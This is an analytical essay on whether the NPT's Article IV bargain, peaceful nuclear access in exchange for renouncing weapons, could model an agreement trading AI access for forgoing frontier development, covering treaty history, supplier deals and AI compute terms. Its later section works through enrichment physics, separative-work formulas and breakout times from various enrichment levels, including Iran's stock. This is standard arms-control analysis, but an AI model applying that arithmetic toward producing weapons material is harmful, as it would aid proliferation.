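# Guaranteed access to peaceful AI in return for forgoing frontier development: the model of NPT Article IV

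## What would the bargain exchange?

A guaranteed-access agreement for artificial intelligence (AI) would be between states that can build the most capable AI systems and states that agree not to build them. Suppose a country of thirty million people, with good universities and a few data centres, drops its plan for a national model to rival the American and Chinese ones. In return, a state that already has such models promises the country's hospitals, ministries and firms access to them, engineers to help adapt them to local languages and laws, and enough computing power to run them.

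Proposals for this trade are usually based on nuclear policy. Article IV of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy by states that have renounced nuclear weapons, and commits better-equipped states to help them. In both settings, a supplier state with advanced technology promises access to a recipient state, which accepts limits on what it builds. For AI, the recipient gives up frontier development, which means training systems at least as capable as the best existing ones. In return, it gets peaceful access, which can mean the use of models, computing power, adaptation of a model or technical help, for purposes the agreement permits.

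### From Atoms for Peace to the NPT

The nuclear bargain began as an offer with hardly any conditions. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), delivered to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December, US President Dwight Eisenhower said that the American monopoly on atomic weapons had ended several years earlier and that other nations, possibly all of them, would eventually acquire the knowledge behind the weapons. He proposed that governments with nuclear programmes give part of their stockpiles of uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency, which would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and electricity for regions short of power. Eisenhower expected the first contributions to be small, but he hoped they would begin to shrink the stocks available for bombs. He also saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before anyone had agreed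 on a worldwide system of inspection.

Nowhere in the speech did he ask the countries receiving the material to forswear the bomb. That condition came later, and in stages.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) came first. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 nations approved its Statute in October 1956, and the agency officially came into being when Eisenhower signed the American ratification on 29 July 1957. Under Article II of the Statute, the agency should "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Harry Law and Lewis Ho, 2023) considers whether this dual mission could be a pattern for AI. Article III allows the agency to supply materials and equipment, act as an intermediary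 when one member supplies another, arrange the training of experts, and apply safeguards to whatever is provided through it. A country that accepted help therefore promised not to use that help for military purposes, but it could still run a separate weapons programme without breaking the promise.

The United States was already providing some of the help. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, opened an international school of nuclear science in March 1955. Its first 40 students, from 20 countries, spent seven months studying the unclassified theory and technology of reactors. By the time the school closed in 1965, 800 people had taken part. The United States also sent research reactors abroad, with the enriched uranium to fuel them.

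The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, added the renunciation. At least 190 states have joined it, by the count in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. The treaty sorts them by a date. A state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 is a nuclear-weapon state, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office), has eleven articles, and five of them carry the exchange:

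- Article I: nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states undertake not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. All parties agree to export such material, and the special equipment for processing it, to those states only under safeguards.
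- Article IV: the treaty leaves untouched the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy in conformity with Articles I and II, and the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. How much a supplier has to hand over is in dispute: Ford (2005), in *NPT Article IV*, held for the United States that no party owes another any particular technology.
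- Article VI: every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament.

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author describe Atoms for Peace as a "grand bargain" in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. That fairly describes where the policy ended up, but the recipients' side of the deal was not complete in the documents until Article II of the NPT, fifteen years after the Atoms for Peace speech.

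The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but Article X lets any of them leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Goodman (2026) reported in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the latest review conference, in May 2026, ended in deadlock over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also each deadlocked over a single regional issue.

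### Enrichment, reprocessing and safeguards

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs use the same two materials, uranium and plutonium, and most of Article IV's technical terms concern how a country obtains them in usable form.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238. Only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, and most reactors need a higher share, which enrichment provides. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes the usual method. Operators feed uranium gas into cylinders that spin at high speed (gas centrifuges). The uranium-238 is about one percent heavier, so it moves towards the outer edge, and the machine can separate the gas into a stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, a plant links many of them into cascades,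 in which each stage takes the richer gas from the one before.

Nearly all commercial reactor fuel is enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235. Naval reactors, some research reactors and nuclear weapons use highly enriched uranium, which is anything above 20 percent. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives a figure of at least 90 percent for weapons.

Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel along with intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing extracts it chemically. In the standard process, described in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Plutonium Separation in Nuclear Power Programs* (2015), a plant chops up the cooled fuel rods, dissolves their contents in hot nitric acid and mixes the solution with an organic solvent. The solvent takes up the uranium and plutonium and leaves most of the waste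 behind. The United States developed reprocessing for its wartime bomb project. From the 1960s several countries also used it on fuel from power stations, because they expected to need plutonium to start up a new generation of reactors. Few of those reactors ever ran, but the plutonium accumulated. In 2015 the panel estimated that the world's separated civilian stock was enough for more than 30,000 bombs.

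Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that check whether permitted technology is being put to forbidden use. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. IAEA inspectors then measure the material, attach seals that reveal tampering, install surveillance, take environmental samples and compare their findings with the state's records. For most NPT parties, the agency has to establish that the declaration is both correct and complete. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle that ends with a formal conclusion about each state.

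The system sets quantities and deadlines for detecting diversion. Eight kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which a bomb cannot be ruled out. If a state diverts that much, the agency aims to find out within a month, or within three months if the material is in irradiated fuel, from which the state would first have to extract it. For low-enriched uranium, the quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 and the deadline is a year, because the material would need further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. Safeguards are meant to deter diversion by making early detection likely, since seals cannot physically prevent it. If the agency detects diversion, its board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

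### Models, weights and compute

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input (a question, a photograph, a page of code) into an output. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, feeds in enormous amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes this initial training from "post-training", in which developers refine the model for specific tasks. It finds that recent gains come increasingly from post-training.

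All of this happens on specialised chips, which developers wire together by the thousand in data centres. The usual measure of training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per weight for every token of training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. Take a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data:

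6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Running the finished model takes far less compute than training it, at about two operations per weight per token. An answer of a thousand tokens then takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the compute used for training could produce thirty billion such answers. These are round numbers for illustration. In practice the gap can narrow, because developers now let models work through many intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per answer. Bengio and colleagues report that this has brought large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A country that wants only to use AI, not to train a frontier model, therefore still needs a lot of chips, either its own or someone else's.

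How the recipient gets access to the model matters as much as which model it is. The supplier can keep the weights on its own servers and let people in the recipient state send requests over the internet. It then sees the traffic, can refuse some requests, and can revoke access at any time. Alternatively, the supplier can hand over the weights. The recipient can then copy them, run them on its own chips and change them without asking, and the supplier cannot take them back.

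Two further techniques, fine-tuning and distillation, come up in almost every discussion of shared AI. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts an existing model, for instance to a country's tax code or to a language with few written sources. It takes little compute. By the rule of thumb above, fine-tuning the 100-billion-weight model on ten million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the original training compute. Distillation trains a second model on a strong model's answers to a great many questions, and the second model acquires some of the first one's abilities. This doesn't require access to the strong model's weights, so a customer with ordinary access through a server can attempt it.

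### The two bargains side by side

The nearest thing to an Article IV package for AI is a menu that O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, drew up with Eisenhower's speech in mind. Recipient states could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help in tailoring them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, support for building up expertise at home, and cash. The "NPT for AI" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) corresponds more to Article III, since its members would refuse large shipments of the most advanced chips to states that fail to comply with safeguards. With those two proposals as a guide, the parts line up roughly like this:

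| | Nuclear bargain | AI bargain |
|---|---|---|
| What the recipient renounces | Making or acquiring nuclear weapons | Frontier development |
| The technology it may use | Research and power reactors | Trained models, through the supplier's servers or as weights |
| What that technology runs on | Uranium fuel, usually enriched | Compute: chips in the country, or time on the supplier's |
| Know-how | Training courses, exchange of experts | Fine-tuning for local needs, training of engineers |
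| Checks | IAEA safeguards on nuclear material | Monitoring of chips and large data centres |
| What the supplier promises besides help | To pass no weapons on, and to negotiate towards disarmament | In O'Keefe's plan, to regulate its own frontier developers for safety |

The pairs in the table match only loosely, especially in the first two rows. A reactor and a bomb are different objects, and a country can own one without the other. Permitted and forbidden AI models, however, are both sets of weights that developers produce by the same methods on the same chips. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of "weapons-grade" material to mark the boundary.

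O'Keefe also warns that if a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the compute and weights that others had shared with it, the sharing would have undermined the limits it was meant to secure. Nuclear specialists have long had the same worry about permitted activities that give a country the ability to make a forbidden thing quickly, which they call latent capability. Every version of the bargain, nuclear or AI, therefore depends on whether the technology the recipient may have brings it closer to the technology it has given up.

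## What does Article IV oblige suppliers to provide?

Article IV has two paragraphs. The first protects each state's right to pursue its own peaceful nuclear activities, and the second promises cooperation between states. Many of the disputes over the article come from reading that promise as strongly as the right.

### The wording

Under paragraph 1, no part of the treaty may be read as limiting the "inalienable right" of every party to pursue the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy, so long as its purposes are peaceful. This clause leaves an existing right intact and does not create a new one. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, traces the right to the general freedom of sovereign states to use natural resources as they see fit.

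The sentence in Article IV that calls the right "inalienable" also attaches conditions to it. The right holds "without discrimination" and "in conformity with Articles I and II", which contain the promises not to spread, make or seek nuclear weapons. The final document of the 2000 review conference added Article III, on safeguards, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, did the same at its 2006 summit. So even the states that read the right most broadly have accepted that it comes with inspections.

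In paragraph 2, all parties undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" and have a right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for the needs of poorer regions.

This is weak language for a state hoping to receive something. Facilitating an exchange means making it easier, which falls well short of handing anything over. The paragraph sets no quantity, price or deadline, and names no technology or supplier. The drafters were more exact in Article V, on the use of nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which required suppliers to charge as little as possible for the explosive devices and nothing for research and development.

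### Does the right include enrichment?

The wording matters most for enrichment, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Iran has argued hardest for the broad reading. In 2025 its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said Iran would resume talks with Washington if the United States recognised its rights under the NPT. Sokolski and Squassoni (2025), in *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, took this as a demand that Washington accept Iranian enrichment. Iran also claims that sanctions on its nuclear programme and attacks on its facilities violate its rights under the treaty.

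The text gives the broad reading some support. Paragraph 1 covers "production" as well as use, and developing countries point out that the treaty does not separate "sensitive" technologies from others. If the right applies without discrimination, it is also hard to see why the Netherlands should have a freedom that Iran lacks. Iran did not invent the broad reading. Sokolski's *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (2010), a collection of essays critical of that reading, lists Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, South Africa, Brazil and the United States among the governments that shared it.

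Sokolski and Squassoni reply that the treaty deliberately omits any right to make nuclear fuel. During the negotiations, some countries tried and failed to write in a right to the entire fuel cycle, while others wanted to prohibit national fuel-making altogether. In February 1966 the Swedish delegate, Alva Myrdal, described the route to a bomb as a long ladder and asked which rung the treaty should block, because a ban on the final act of manufacture would come late. A month later the Burmese delegate, U Maung Maung Gyi, proposed blocking the production of fissionable material. According to Sokolski and Squassoni, the diplomats who raised this concern were told that the negotiators would deal with it later, but the negotiators never did.

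This history supports the critics less than they suggest. Sweden and Burma were describing a prohibition that the finished treaty doesn't contain. The failed amendments show that the negotiators declined to guarantee access to the fuel cycle, not that they banned it. Goodman also reports that the United States told other governments during the negotiations that they could enrich uranium and stockpile it, as long as both the process and the product were under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. Goodman treats these statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the text and decided together which amendments to accept.

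On the better reading, then, a state in good standing may enrich uranium under safeguards. Article IV doesn't name enrichment, but nothing in the treaty forbids it. Sokolski and Squassoni have a stronger argument about policy. They argue that inspectors cannot detect diversion early enough to prevent a bomb, so allowing enrichment was a mistake from the start.

Iran's legal difficulty lies in Article IV's conditions. In 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, and in September 2005 the agency's board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. The United States also concluded that the undeclared programme was meant to produce weapons, which would violate Article II. Once a state has broken the safeguards rules, others no longer have to presume that its enrichment is peaceful. The complaint about UN sanctions is weak because the Security Council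 imposed them under the UN Charter, which is older than the NPT and which the NPT did not alter. As for the attacks, Goodman notes that many countries, though not all, consider strikes on nuclear facilities a violation of the laws of war. Any such violation would not depend on what Article IV means.

### Benefits without the technology

Robert Zarate, in a chapter of Sokolski's collection, offers a reading under which suppliers could refuse to provide enrichment technology and still keep their promise. He starts from Article V, written in the 1960s, when many governments expected nuclear explosives to be useful for digging canals and mines. Because a device that can dig a canal is also a bomb, the treaty left the devices with the nuclear-weapon states and promised everyone else the benefits. A country that wanted a canal could ask a nuclear-weapon state to carry out the explosion as a service.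 No country ever applied, and the 1995 review conference recorded that the expected benefits had not materialised.

Zarate applies the same principle to fuel. Under the treaty's preamble, the "benefits" of peaceful applications should be available to all parties, and the American negotiator William Foster presented the first version of Article IV in August 1967 as an elaboration of the preamble's principle. On this view, a supplier may withhold enrichment plants as long as it makes the benefit, reactor fuel, available another way. Zarate would also limit the right to activities that make economic sense and that the IAEA can effectively safeguard.

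This is a strained reading of the treaty. The negotiators wrote the service model into Article V but left it out of Article IV, a few lines earlier. Conformity with Article III also requires a state to accept safeguards, but the claim that the right lapses wherever inspectors might be too slow goes further than that. Still, the distinction between a technology and its benefits is useful, and American policy later relied on it. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that states forgoing enrichment and reprocessing should have reliable access to fuel at reasonable cost.

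Ford, presenting the proposal to the 2005 review conference, said that more than 170 parties had already decided that the two technologies were costly and unnecessary, so most countries seemed to have nothing to lose by agreeing. But Australia, Canada, South Africa, Jordan and Argentina, as well as Iran, were unwilling to give up the option. A state may refuse to give up the right to build an enrichment plant even if it has no plans to build one.

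### Does anyone have to supply?

Even if a state may enrich uranium, it does not follow that anyone must help it do so. Some developing countries argue that Article IV's phrase "the fullest possible exchange" entitles them to all fuel-cycle technology. Ford argued that the word "possible" implies limits, and that suppliers should withhold assistance they believe would help a country towards a weapon. He considered export controls, sanctions and the interception of shipments consistent with Article IV. In his view, states that break Articles I, II or III should receive no peaceful nuclear assistance from other governments or the IAEA.

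The negotiating record supports Ford's narrow reading of the duty, though one would expect that reading from someone speaking for a major exporter that was also the largest contributor to the IAEA's assistance programme. Several countries proposed an obligation to supply nuclear fuel, and the negotiators did not adopt it. Goodman adds that the United States stated at the time that paragraph 2 would not override national laws, intellectual property rights or export controls, and would not compel anyone to provide material or technology, so the countries that signed in 1968 had been told of these limits.

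Paragraph 2 has still produced some assistance. The IAEA spent $2.5 million on technical assistance in 1968 and $156 million in 2024, which by Goodman's calculation is about 50 percent more than growth in prices, population and membership would explain. The money funds work such as radiation therapy for cancer and the control of disease-carrying insects. Some donors gave extra for projects in NPT countries as a visible reward for membership. Buyers mostly get reactors separately, through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Six countries used nuclear power in 1968, and more than thirty do today. Much of what recipients have gained therefore came from trade that suppliers wanted anyway, on terms that suppliers largely set.

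### How suppliers narrowed the exchange

Those terms became stricter after India used American and Canadian civilian aid to develop a nuclear device, which it tested in 1974 and described as peaceful. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which published its first guidelines in 1977 and now has 48 members. Its guidelines go further than Article III of the NPT by also covering ordinary industrial goods that have nuclear uses and by setting tougher conditions for enrichment and reprocessing.

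In 2011 the group tightened those conditions again. Members should now export enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a country that has full IAEA safeguards and an Additional Protocol, or a suitable regional arrangement in the meantime. An Additional Protocol lets inspectors visit places where a state has declared no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, and follow up signs of secret activity. The IAEA developed it after Iraq and North Korea showed how much the standard inspections could miss. The guidelines are not binding, so each member decides how strictly to apply them.

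American law adds its own conditions. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a formal "123 agreement" before any major nuclear cooperation. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) lists the nine criteria these agreements must meet. Among other things, the partner must keep everything it receives under safeguards permanently and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing any of the material. If it tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand its goods back.

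The United Arab Emirates went further in 2009 and agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment American officials call the "gold standard". Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 such agreements in force, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet this standard. A clause in the Emirates' agreement allows them to reopen it if a neighbour gets better terms from Washington.

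Few countries enrich uranium. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites a count of 14 by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Nine of the 14 have nuclear weapons, which leaves five countries without them that use the disputed freedom to enrich. Export controls don't fully explain the small number, because buying fuel is usually cheaper than making it.

### The Saudi and South Korean terms

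Saudi Arabia refused the Emirati terms for more than a decade. The kingdom insisted on keeping the full enrichment rights it believes the NPT gives it, according to J Street's *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, a briefing by an American advocacy group. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement that does not require it to renounce enrichment or adopt an Additional Protocol. As of 3 December, the 30-year agreement was expected to take effect later that month, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

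Saudi Arabia obtained a procedure under which the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in the kingdom is worthwhile. Material covered by the agreement may then be enriched only if both sides consent in writing, up to 5 percent uranium-235, or up to 20 percent after a further study. Menton points out that the text does not oblige the United States to supply any sensitive technology. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, because the country doesn't yet have a reactor.

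The inspection terms are the weaker part of the deal. Instead of an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement gives the IAEA short-notice access to sites where the United States and Saudi Arabia cooperate. The Arms Control Association concludes that this agreement would probably not give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere, and that the deal departs from the NSG's 2011 condition. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years if the study comes out against an American-built plant. The public text includes no such term, though two side letters remain confidential.

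A day after the announcement, President Donald Trump said the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. That condition is unrelated to nuclear safeguards and does not appear in the agreement.

South Korea has a large nuclear industry and has been asking for longer. Its 2015 agreement with the United States lets a joint commission approve enrichment to below 20 percent. Seoul wanted consent in advance, as Japan has for reprocessing, but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). Washington dropped its opposition to South Korean enrichment in November 2025, though it will not transfer its own technology. Formal negotiations on the 2025 summit agreements opened in June 2026 (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*).

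In July, a Korea Times editorial, *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), used the Saudi deal to argue for South Korea's own rights, contrasting Washington's flexibility towards Riyadh with its treatment of an ally. In November, *높아진 '핵잠수함, 농축·재처리 허들' 어떻게 넘어야 하나* (유, 2026), an analysis for the South Korean news agency Newspim, reported expectations that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress would make expanded enrichment and reprocessing rights harder to obtain.

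The Emirates, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Japan have the same rights under Article IV, but their terms differ because each negotiated separately with a supplier that was free to refuse.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The NPT's parties could have clarified some of this at their conference in April and May 2026, but they adopted nothing. Peaceful use was one of five themes in the final draft. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had cut the draft from thirteen pages to eight in search of agreement, but on 22 May he decided not to put it forward for adoption.

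Viet named one sentence as a very important reason for the lack of consensus: "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Article II already forbids this to Iran and every other non-nuclear-weapon state. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran would not accept being singled out, and it objected that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that the last draft kept only general language on attacks or threats against peaceful nuclear facilities. The American delegate said his government had been ready to join a consensus on that draft.

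One of the disputes the conference left unresolved bears on Article IV: whether accepting inspections should give a country's nuclear plants any protection from attack. Delegations were not divided over medical isotopes or power stations. Two months before the conference, Goodman had called debates over the scope of the Article IV right "both bitter and pointless" and predicted that only text repeating the treaty's own words could win agreement.

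The next review conference is in 2031. Amending the treaty is hardly an alternative. A majority of the parties would have to ratify the change, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's board, and it would bind only the states that ratified it.

### Choices for an AI clause

Drafters would have to decide whether an AI agreement should state a right to use AI or a duty to supply it. "Every party has the right to use AI for peaceful purposes" would require nothing of suppliers and give recipients little they could not already buy. A duty would need to specify an amount and a price, for instance a yearly quantity of computing time at no more than domestic customers pay. Article V is a better precedent for this than Article IV because it includes a rule on charges. A state giving up frontier development has good reason to insist on figures, because the word "facilitate"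 in Article IV has turned out to oblige suppliers to do so little.

The choice of technologies is harder. If the clause covers "peaceful AI" in general, a recipient can argue that training a very large model for medical research is peaceful, much as Iran argues about centrifuges. A list would settle more. It could include use of models through the supplier's servers, fine-tuning, and perhaps the weights of models below some level of training compute. But AI changes quickly, and a list in a treaty as hard to amend as the NPT would soon be out of date, so a technical body would need the power to revise it. The drafters could also follow Article V and promise only a service, in which the supplier runs the model and the recipient gets the results. In any case, they should deal with weights explicitly, because the NPT doesn't mention enrichment and governments are still arguing about it.

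An AI agreement would also have to specify who owes the access. Article IV places its duty on all parties, so in practice no recipient can hold a particular supplier to it. Private companies own most of the leading AI models, so a government that promises access to them needs contracts or domestic laws that bind the developers. If it reserves its existing laws and intellectual property rights, as the United States did in the 1960s, it could be promising very little. Recipients may also want a clause like the Emirates', so that nobody gets better terms later, but a single generous exception could then loosen the limits for everyone.

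Finally, the clause would have to settle when a recipient loses its access, and who decides. On Ford's account, each supplier judges for itself, which lets it act quickly but leaves the recipient exposed if the supplier's government changes its mind. Waiting for an international body is fairer but slower. About two years passed between the IAEA's confirmation of Iran's undeclared activities and its board's formal finding. A compromise would let a supplier suspend access for a fixed period on stated evidence, but end access only after an independent finding. The agreement could also list every permitted ground for suspension, so that a supplier could not add a demand like the one about the Abraham Accords after signing.

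## How does civilian enrichment bring a state close to a bomb?

Enriching uranium for power stations uses the same kind of centrifuges as enriching it for weapons. To turn reactor fuel into weapons material, operators feed the enriched gas through the centrifuges again until it is rich enough. Most of the work goes into raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.7 percent to 4 percent, so getting from there to 90 percent is comparatively easy.

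In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 140 atoms of uranium-238. In fuel enriched to 4 percent, it comes with 24, and uranium enriched to 90 percent has only one atom of uranium-238 for every nine of uranium-235. Enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238, and a plant that makes reactor fuel has already removed more than 80 percent of it.

### Separative work

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). The degree of enrichment would be a poor measure because it depends on what goes into the machine. As the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, a centrifuge filled with a single isotope enriches nothing, though it runs exactly as it would with a mixture. The physicist Paul Dirac solved this in 1941 by giving each quantity of gas a "value" that depends on its composition. The separative work is the value that the plant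 adds. The formula, in SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* and other introductions, is:

W = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

F is the mass of uranium fed in, P is the mass of enriched product, and T is the mass of the depleted remainder, called tails. Each x is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope, so W includes the work of depleting the tails. No uranium is lost, so F = P + T, and the mass of uranium-235 fed in likewise equals the total in the product and tails.

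Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent) and leaves tails of 0.3 percent. It needs 218.2 kilograms of feed and leaves 217.2 kilograms of tails:

W = 1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

Now suppose the plant starts with 4 percent fuel and stops stripping the tails once they are back at 0.711 percent. It needs only 27.15 kilograms of feed:

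W = 1.758 + (26.15 × 4.869) − (27.15 × 2.924) ≈ 50 SWU

The other 143 units, about three-quarters of the total, went into making the fuel, and a state can do all of that work openly to supply a power station.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state would need to make the forbidden thing once it decided to. For uranium, analysts usually count the time to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. By the IAEA's measure that is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent uranium. Take a plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year that starts from 4 percent fuel. It has to do 27.8 × 49.7, or about 1,380 SWU, which takes 101 days. The same calculation for other starting points gives:

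| Starting uranium | Feed per kg of 90% uranium | Work still needed per kg | Share of work already done | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 SWU | None | 391 days |
| 4% | 27 kg | 50 SWU | 74% | 101 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 16 SWU | 92% | 32 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4 SWU | 98% | 8 days |

A plant can be big enough for a weapons programme but far too small for a power programme. This small plant could make a little under a tonne of 4 percent fuel a year, while a large power reactor uses twenty tonnes or more. A plant that could supply one such reactor would have a capacity of over 100,000 SWU a year, and could go from 4 percent fuel to a bomb's worth in about five days.

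These figures assume that the plant runs perfectly. Real operators would lose time rearranging the cascades and filling them with gas, and would lose some material too. They would also have to turn the gas into metal and build the rest of the bomb, although a state could do much of that beforehand. Breakout time is therefore the minimum time needed to produce the material, not a usable weapon. But the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, and the small plant would finish in eight days if it started with uranium enriched to 60 percent. Inspectors can visit more often than the target requires, but they would still have only days to raise the alarm.

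### Latent capability and hedging

A state with a large civilian enrichment plant has a latent capability to make weapons material, whether or not anyone in its government wants the plant for that reason. Hedging is a policy of building or keeping that capability on purpose while putting off the decision to use it, so whether a state is hedging depends on its leaders' intentions.

The capability consists of material, facilities and trained people. Material shortens breakout time the most, as the table shows, but inspectors can weigh it and a state can ship it abroad. Facilities take years to build, and an enemy can bomb them. Trained people cannot make a bomb without the other two, but they can rebuild a lost facility, and a supplier cannot take back what it has taught them.

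### India and Pakistan

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a civilian reactor rather than enriched uranium. Canada had supplied the CIRUS research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied its heavy water, which slows neutrons so that a reactor can run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. It then built its own reprocessing plant, extracted the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a device that it called peaceful. India had not joined the NPT, so the dispute was over whether the test broke its promises to its suppliers.

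For a decade before India's nuclear test, Canada and the United States had told India that no nuclear explosive could count as exclusively peaceful under their agreements, but India never accepted this interpretation. The American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter described the episode in a 1976 essay, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). After the test, American officials denied that India had violated anything except Canada's own reading of the terms. According to Wohlstetter, they also went to great lengths to hide the use of American heavy water. By then the United States had trained 1,100 Indian nuclear physicists and engineers. India might have reached a bomb without any of this help, since it had able scientists and built the reprocessing plant itself, and one case cannot settle what statistical studies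 of many countries try to measure. But India got the reactor through this help, and a promise of peaceful use didn't stop it from using the reactor for a weapon.

Pakistan obtained centrifuge designs that no supplier had agreed to share. In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan began working for a Dutch engineering subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium for power stations. Khan copied centrifuge designs and took them home at the end of 1975, along with the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan built an enrichment plant at Kahuta and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

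Strict export rules would not have stopped Khan from taking the drawings, because nobody exported them. Once he had the information, he could copy it and sell the copies, which is impossible with a shipment of fuel. Pakistan still needed years of work and many foreign purchases to turn the drawings into a working plant, and suppliers could have watched for those purchases.

### Iran's 60 percent uranium

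Iran based its first centrifuges on designs from Khan's network. By June 2025 it had accumulated a large stock of enriched uranium, most of it suitable at best for reactor fuel. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the stock included 2,391.1 kilograms enriched to below 2 percent, 6,024.4 kilograms to up to 5 percent, 184.1 kilograms to up to 20 percent and 440.9 kilograms to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, just over ten times the IAEA's measure for one bomb. Enriching all 440.9 kilograms to 90 percent would take roughly 1,200 SWU, which the small plant described above could do in less than three months.

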